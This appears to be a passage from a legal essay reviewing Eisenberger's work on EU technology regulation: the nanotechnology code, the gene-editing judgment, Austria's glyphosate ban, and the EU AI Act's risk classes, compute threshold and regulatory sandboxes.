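Eisenberger disagrees on the last point. *EU-Verhaltenskodex Nanotechnologie* (Eisenberger 2012) examines the code's democratic and rule-of-law aspects, and she and Nentwich reused parts of it in their dossier for the Institut für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung (2012). Their rule-of-law objection to vague terms also covers the priority for research in the general interest, which the code does not adequately define. The code does give some examples. Research on risk assessment methods qualifies, research on artificial viruses that could cause disease should not be funded, and nobody should do research solely to enhance human abilities. A chemist applying for a grant has to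 guess whether work that falls between these examples qualifies.

The examples also show why democracy is at issue. Citizens disagree on moral grounds about whether scientists may try to enhance healthy people. The Commission answered this question in a recommendation after a three-month public consultation, without needing a vote in any parliament. Vöneky and von Achenbach wrote their early opinion on the code for a Max Planck research group on the democratic legitimacy of ethical decisions.

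Eisenberger called the code "a Potential Infringement of the Freedom of Science" in the title of a 2010 lecture at Harvard. Austria's constitution protects any serious attempt to gain new knowledge in a methodical and verifiable way, and the chemist's project would qualify even if it served no general interest. The code could gain force in Austria as it did in the Netherlands. Some Austrian universities have ethics commissions that judge research by unspecified ethical principles, and at Salzburg this can lead to a prohibition. Such a commission could use the code to specify those principles. The science ministry could also write the code into its agreements with universities. This would bind the university, but according to legal scholars, a mere reference to the code would not be enough to bind the individual researcher. Eisenberger and Nentwich note that to prevent such effects, the binding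 text has to state again that compliance is voluntary.

Defenders of codes can accept that safeguard, since a truly voluntary code doesn't violate anyone's freedom. But if laboratories ignore the code, it won't protect people from a dangerous material. If the risk is serious enough that scientists must comply, the rule belongs in a statute, where a parliament has to define its terms and a court can review them.

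### Gene editing and the exemption for older techniques

Gene editing lets breeders change a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding DNA from another species. Breeders have long produced mutations more crudely, by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful plants. The EU's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) exempts mutagenesis, the deliberate production of mutations. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and other groups went to court over whether the exemption also covers the new techniques.

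In case C-528/16, decided on 25 July 2018, the Court of Justice held that plants produced by mutagenesis are GMOs, because breeders alter their genetic material in a way that does not occur naturally. It read the exemption for mutagenesis narrowly. The directive's preamble exempts organisms obtained through techniques with a long safety record, but most gene-editing techniques emerged after 2001. The court reasoned that their risks might be similar to those of inserting foreign genes, and that a broad exemption would conflict with the precautionary principle. Gene-edited plants therefore need a risk assessment and authorisation before anyone may grow or sell them, and they must be traceable and labelled.

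Precaution had a different function in the gene-editing case than in *Pfizer*, where the judges asked whether the Council had enough scientific support to withdraw a particular product. The legislature had already made authorisation the normal rule for GMOs, and the court used precaution to interpret an exception to that rule, which did not require evidence that any particular plant was dangerous.

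This approach has some logic, because decades of safe use are evidence of safety that the new techniques lacked. But it is odd that if two wheat plants carry the same mutation, one produced by radiation and the other by gene editing, only the gene-edited plant needs authorisation. An inspector with only the plants may be unable to tell them apart. Radiation also causes many unintended random mutations. These are good reasons to change the directive, but weaker grounds for blaming the judges who had to apply it.

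Eisenberger commented on the judgment in a 2019 note in the journal *ÖZW*. The note's title translates as "Genome editing in plant breeding: effects of European ostrich policy". In German, "ostrich policy" means refusing to look at an unwelcome fact. The title criticizes how Europe handles gene editing, but it does not reject precaution.

The EU legislature has since moved away from the court's solution. In July 2023 the Commission proposed a regulation on plants from new genomic techniques, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on a compromise in December 2025. Under the compromise, plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding are exempt from most GMO rules once an authority has confirmed that they qualify. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot qualify. These and all other plants from new genomic techniques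 still need authorisation, and member states may prohibit their cultivation. The agreed text provides for a two-year transition, so in late 2026 breeders must still follow the 2001 directive as the court interpreted it.

The new rules raise the same difficulty as the 50% threshold for nanomaterials. The Commission's proposal drew the line at 20 genetic modifications, and nobody can show that a plant with 21 is more dangerous than one with 20. A fixed number gives breeders certainty, but choosing it is a political decision about how much uncertainty to accept. In the lighter category, only seeds and other planting material carry a label, so a farmer can avoid these plants more easily than a shopper can.

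### The weak legal basis of Austria's glyphosate ban

The question of who may decide became more pressing with glyphosate. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the weedkiller as probably carcinogenic in 2015, but the EU's agencies did not consider that classification justified. In 2019, shortly before an election, Austria's National Council voted to ban glyphosate from 1 January 2020.

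EU law requires member states to send the Commission drafts of technical rules so that it can object before they become law. Austria instead sent a statute that parliament had already passed. The statute would enter into force only if Austria had notified it, a three-month waiting period had expired and the Commission had not issued a detailed opinion. The chancellor then had to announce that these conditions had been met. The Commission replied that it could not comment on the content because Austria had broken the notification procedure. Austrian media reported that the ban could go ahead.

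In a guest commentary for Die Presse (2019), Dragana Damjanovic and Eisenberger, who had both worked on a national feasibility study on phasing out glyphosate, call this an astonishing view. They admit that a purely formal reading favours the ban, since Austria had notified something, the period had expired and no detailed opinion had arrived. But notification is meant to let the Commission examine a draft, and Austria had made that impossible. They conclude that the chancellor was legally obliged not to announce that the conditions had been met. Doing so would have risked infringement proceedings, and the ban might not have worked, because national authorities must disregard technical rules that a state has failed to notify. Whether this also applies to rules notified incorrectly was an open question.

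Besides objecting to the procedure, they doubted that a blanket ban would comply with EU law, so they saw little sense in simply notifying the same text again as a draft. The division of powers helps explain their doubt. The EU approves the active substance, and member states authorise the products that contain it. A national law against every glyphosate product cancels the EU's approval in that country without any assessment of particular products or uses.

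Damjanovic and Eisenberger argued that EU law allows far-reaching limits on glyphosate in private gardens, in public places used by vulnerable people and in nature reserves, as well as much stricter conditions for farmers. Each of these limits responds to a specific exposure, which makes it easier to justify as proportionate than a total ban, though an opponent of glyphosate could object that they leave most of it on the fields.

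The chancellor, Brigitte Bierlein, did not announce the ban. In *Glyphosat*, a commentary in a farming magazine, Altmann (2020) argues that the procedural error left her no choice. In 2021 parliament prohibited private use and use in sensitive places such as playgrounds, which is close to part of what Damjanovic and Eisenberger had suggested.

The conflict between national caution and EU approval has continued. In November 2023 the Commission renewed its approval of glyphosate until 2033. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Handlungsspielräume Deutschlands für ein nationales Glyphosatverbot nach EU-Recht* (2024) examines whether the ban promised by Germany's governing coalition was still compatible with EU law. More than 121,000 Austrians signed a petition for a total ban on the model of Luxembourg, but as the Freedom Party politician Schmiedlechner told parliament, a Luxembourg court had struck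 that ban down in 2023. In the same debate, recorded by Parlament Österreich, a speaker for the Social Democrats, who had supported the 2019 ban, called for solutions at EU level. Two German organisations, Aurelia Stiftung and Deutsche Umwelthilfe, had already asked the Commission in January 2024 to review its decision, according to the Europäische Kommission's *Bewertung der Begründung des Antrags auf interne Überprüfung der Durchführungsverordnung (EU) 2023/2660*.

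## AI risk classes and supervised testing under the EU AI Act

A weedkiller needs official approval before anyone may sell it in Austria, but in April 2024 a company could release an AI language model without any outside check of its quality, even if millions of people started using it within weeks. In *Regulating AI*, a guest article for the University of Vienna's magazine, Eisenberger (2024) asks why a Viennese sausage stand has to meet more requirements than a "socio-technological experiment worth billions".

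Data protection, copyright and competition law already applied to AI companies, but Eisenberger observes a reluctance to use them. Meanwhile, the European Commission under Ursula von der Leyen had introduced around 40 further acts, including the much-debated AI Act, which runs to more than 450 pages.

### Why she defends a law she criticises

Eisenberger thinks the Act regulates "too much and too little at the same time". It gives industry expensive and difficult tasks, in language that is partly unwieldy or imprecise, but offers insufficient protection, or none, against dangers such as AI-based weapons and the effects of AI on the climate. She had already made a similar point in the title of a December 2023 keynote in Aarhus, "EU AI Act: Overreach, Underreach, No Reach", which Universität Wien lists among her talks.

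The Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, partly for political reasons and partly because the EU Treaties leave national security to the member states. Lawmakers had more freedom to address AI's effects on the climate but did little with it. Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, must document how much energy a model consumes, but the Act sets no limit on consumption.

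Other critics, such as Raposo (2026) in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, object only to overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. Raposo regards the EU's amendments of July 2026 as mostly cosmetic. Eisenberger calls the Act much better than its reputation. She asks whether people want to live in a world in which AI systems classify them and they gradually turn from holders of fundamental rights into objects controlled by technology. She argues that those who prefer a liberal democracy have to accept that it costs money and takes time and expertise. That is a good answer to people who want no AI law at all, but a critic like Raposo can agree that democracy is expensive and still ask whether a particular documentation duty protects anyone.

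### Which systems the Act prohibits

The English version of Eisenberger's article misstates the Act's basic structure. According to one sentence, the Act prohibits "high-risk systems" and also reduces high risks by imposing strict requirements. Only the second claim is correct. This is probably a translation error, because her examples correctly distinguish between prohibited and high-risk systems.

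Article 5 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) prohibits a short list of practices, such as social scoring and inferring employees' emotions at work. Since 2 December 2026, it has also prohibited systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

High-risk systems are legal if they meet strict requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or because of its use, such as selecting job applicants or deciding on public benefits. The provider must manage risks, check training data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The Act requires only transparency for some other systems. Eisenberger mentions Fred, the Austrian finance ministry's chatbot, which must make clear to taxpayers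 that they are communicating with an AI. The Act imposes hardly any requirements on most remaining systems, such as spam filters.

Even high-risk systems do not usually need a permit. Ahern (2025) explains in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that the Act is modelled on product safety law, so providers show conformity through set procedures, often by following voluntary standards, and no public authority evaluates and authorises the system. For most of the listed uses, providers assess conformity themselves. The comparison with the sausage stand therefore remains partly valid.

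The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Eisenberger has long criticised the power of private standards bodies, whose delay helped cause this postponement. The same amendments affect another of her examples, a robotic care assistant in a retirement home. If the robot counts as machinery, only a small part of the AI Act now applies to it, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law.

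Eisenberger's example of a prohibited system predicts from citizenship or place of residence alone whether people will commit a crime. Article 5 supports her example because it bans predictions of a person's risk of offending that rest solely on profiling or personality traits. The Act's preamble mentions nationality and place of residence and, like Eisenberger, refers to the presumption of innocence.

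The ban is narrower than her example may suggest. Police may use AI to support an officer's assessment of a suspect if verifiable facts already link that person to a crime. Systems that base their assessment of someone's risk of offending on more than profiling alone are legal but classed as high-risk. The ban generally doesn't cover programs that forecast burglaries by district without assessing individuals, although residents of high-scoring districts may still notice more police checks.

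In August 2026 the University of Graz's *Gewinn und Gefahr* presented a representative survey by the data scientist Stefan Thalmann and his team, who found that Austrians' views of AI risks differ clearly from the Act's classes in some cases. The classes may still be right, because respondents may misjudge how likely an error is, and a legal class also reflects which duties are workable. But how much risk people should have to accept is partly a value judgement, so lawmakers who review the list of high-risk uses would have to find out whether people disagree with them about facts or about values.

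### How little the Act gives individuals

Eisenberger's most serious criticism is that the Act mentions fundamental rights and democracy but does not empower individuals, because it leaves the protection of these values mainly to industry and to the administrative bodies that use AI. She considers it almost impossible to take legal action over a violation, and thinks the rights lawmakers added at the last minute change nothing.

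Under Article 27, an office in Graz that wants to use an AI system to assess applications for housing benefit, for example, must first examine whom the system could harm and how staff will oversee it. The office must report the result to the supervisory authority and publish a summary in an EU database. Applicants have no right to take part in this examination. The duty also covers private companies that provide public services, as well as banks and insurers for certain uses, but not private employers who select staff with AI.

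Under Article 86, a person refused a benefit can demand that the benefits office clearly explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The explanation does not entitle her to the benefit, but she may learn from it that the system counted an old debt twice, an error she can raise in an ordinary appeal.

Under Article 85 she can also complain to the supervisory authority. The authority has to take the complaint into account, but the Act does not oblige it to investigate her case or give her a decision she can challenge. Data protection law is stronger here, since people can sue a data protection authority that fails to deal with their complaint. The Commission's AI Office now supervises some systems, including those built into the largest online platforms, and under the amendments the European Union adopted in 2026 it "may" act on a complaint.

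Eisenberger is therefore right that the Act gives individuals little they can enforce, though "almost impossible" is a slight overstatement. The Act provides a right to an explanation and allows consumer organisations to bring collective actions over infringements. The applicant can also rely on data protection law, anti-discrimination law and her right of appeal. But delay weakens her position further, because the duty under Article 27 will not apply until December 2027. Since the right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, an office could argue that it does not apply until then either.

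Eisenberger's essay *Grundrechtliche Herausforderungen durch den Einsatz von KI* (2024) deals with the challenges that AI poses for fundamental rights. In April 2025 she gave the keynote on AI in public administration at an international conference of Austria's pension insurance institution.

### What the computing threshold measures

The Act has separate rules for the language models that Eisenberger began with. In her article, she calls the method for deciding which of them pose a systemic risk "a closed book". Systemic risk means large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model is capable enough to pose this risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it.

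Engineers commonly estimate this number by multiplying the number of a model's parameters (the values it adjusts in training) by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion fragments takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so the presumption applies. Training it on half as many fragments takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

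Developers of models above the threshold must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. Eisenberger lists a copyright strategy among the duties for these models, but the Act requires one from every provider of a general-purpose model. A model needs no approval before release, but the Commission can examine it afterwards. The developer still does most of the checking, so her original complaint is only partly resolved.

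The amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the threshold. If better methods later let a competitor build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, or 5 × 10^24 operations, the presumption would not apply to the competitor's model.

Lawmakers could not measure the danger directly, so they used a threshold for training compute, much like the size thresholds for nanomaterials. The AI Act at least allows for corrections. The Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model trained with less compute as posing a systemic risk, taking into account its abilities and number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is an exception. As algorithms improve, the rules will depend more on these individual decisions, which are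 slower and easier to dispute than a numerical threshold. Eisenberger lectured on the regulation of general-purpose models in Taiwan in March 2025.

### Testing a skin-cancer detector in a sandbox

Lawmakers who know too little about a product can also have it tested. In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests a new product for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Eisenberger spoke in Salzburg in 2022 on the "sense and nonsense" of such schemes. *Regulatory sandboxes in the AI Act* (Buocz, Pfotenhauer and Eisenberger, 2023) uses the case of an AI system that detects skin cancer, tested in an EU member state, to examine whether the sandbox rules in the draft Act could reconcile innovation with safety.

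A company in Vienna might, for example, develop software that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious ones. The software performs well on stored images, but most of them show light skin, and nobody knows how reliable it is in an ordinary doctor's surgery. It is high-risk under the AI Act because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. In a sandbox, the company would agree on a plan with the authority, test the software with doctors and patients, and correct its errors before selling it. The authority would learn how such software fails before thousands of people depend on it. Buocz and colleagues see considerable potential in the scheme.

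They also found several legal problems, including that the draft blurred the boundaries between EU and national jurisdiction. In the Viennese case, EU law governs medical devices, while Austria is responsible for its health service and would run the sandbox. If the authority allowed the company to skip a step that EU device law requires, it might exceed its powers.

The second concern was legality, the principle that authorities need a sufficiently clear legal basis for what they do. The draft left the conditions of admission and the participants' rights and duties to later Commission rules. Neither the company nor its patients could have known from the Act alone what the authority might permit. Equal treatment was also uncertain, because the draft contained no criteria for choosing between the company and a competitor, and a competitor that was turned away would have to prepare for the market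 without the authority's help.

If the software classified a melanoma as harmless and the patient started treatment months late, the company would be liable for the harm under ordinary law, even though an authority had supervised the test. Finally, the draft did not require companies to get informed consent from the people on whom they tested their systems. Eisenberger and Pfotenhauer had spoken in New Orleans in 2019 about how people can opt in and out of such test beds.

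Buocz and colleagues propose a more targeted legal basis inspired by established procedures such as clinical investigations of medical devices. EU law already requires ethical review, patients' consent and a compensation system for these investigations. According to Ahern, the British government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, originally modelled the regulatory sandbox itself on clinical trials of medicines. British regulators then adopted it in 2016 for financial technology, where a failed test usually causes financial loss rather than harm to health.

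### Which objections the final Act answers

The final Act goes furthest towards answering the objection about equal treatment. Authorities must publish fair selection criteria, decide on applications within three months and keep up with demand. Small companies take part free of charge and have priority, which is unequal treatment but has an obvious justification. These access rules are of limited use, however, if a sandbox has room for only a few companies.

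On legality, Articles 57 to 59 are much more detailed than the draft. They require a sandbox plan and a final report, and they regulate when a participant may reuse personal data, such as photographs hospital doctors took for treatment. Important details still depend on Commission rules. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* describes a December 2025 draft of these rules, which limits sandboxes to systems not yet on the market and specifies what each plan must cover.

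The AI Act partly solves the liability problem by exempting participants from administrative fines if they follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but they remain fully liable to anyone they injure. The Regulatory Review reports criticism that this liability may deter developers. Removing it would be worse for the patient with the overlooked melanoma, who would bear the loss from an experiment meant to benefit the company and future patients. Compulsory insurance, as in clinical investigations, would protect the patient and make the company's risk more predictable.

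Article 61 requires informed consent for tests in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, and participants may withdraw at any time without giving reasons. For tests inside a sandbox, the Act only requires the authority and the company to agree on appropriate safeguards. The 2026 amendments require them to include a real-world testing plan where one applies, but the Act still does not expressly state that Article 61 applies inside a sandbox. The patients in Vienna would have to consent anyway if the test counted as a clinical investigation under medical device law. No such second set of rules exists for a system that sorts job applications, so the objection still holds where people have less protection to begin with.

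The amendments also allowed testing outside sandboxes for medical devices, which the 2024 text had excluded. The skin-cancer company can now test under Article 60 with an approved plan, but it must still comply with medical device law.

Lawmakers have only partly settled who is responsible for supervising sandboxes. They have separated EU and national responsibilities more clearly: the AI Office may now run an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, while the skin-cancer detector stays with the national authorities because it is a medical product. Within Austria, however, the data protection authority and other bodies responsible for areas the test involves must also take part. Longo warns in *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes ecosystem* of coordination problems between authorities and across borders.

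### One working sandbox and a new deadline

The 2024 Act required every member state to have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with other states. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament's research service, cites Ahern's count from August 2025, when only Spain had a working sandbox and 16 states had not announced any plans. Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority drew on the experience in guidelines it published that December. In a text also titled *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes a pilot project in which it simulated a sandbox.

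When negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the deadline for setting up sandboxes, Spain's was still the only one in operation. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, and states now have until 2 August 2027. The postponement kept states from breaching EU law, but it also means Europe will have little experience with sandboxes when the first high-risk duties begin four months after the new deadline.

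Companies may also not want to take part. Ahern notes that a sandbox cannot relax the legal rules for participants and that completing one does not create a presumption that the product complies with the Act. The skin-cancer company would receive advice and a report that assessors must take into account, but it would still have to go through the full assessment. Following a recognised standard does create that presumption, so a company might prefer to do that instead. Ahern and Marcelin fear that companies will choose the country with the most lenient sandbox. Buocz and colleagues' concern about equal treatment would then apply between countries as well as between competitors in one country.

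Ahern finds little empirical research on whether sandboxes work and mixed results on competition. Supporters cite Britain's financial sandbox, whose participants raised significantly more capital than comparable companies. This shows that investors valued participation, but not that customers were safer. For the skin-cancer detector, the relevant evidence would be how many melanomas the software missed before and after the test, and in which patients. Authorities could collect such figures, since they must report incidents and lessons learned to the AI Office every year.

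On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a Council recommendation on national sandboxes in general. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up and build a shared European culture of innovation. Like the nanotechnology code of 2008, the recommendation would not be binding, so its effect would depend on whether member states followed it.
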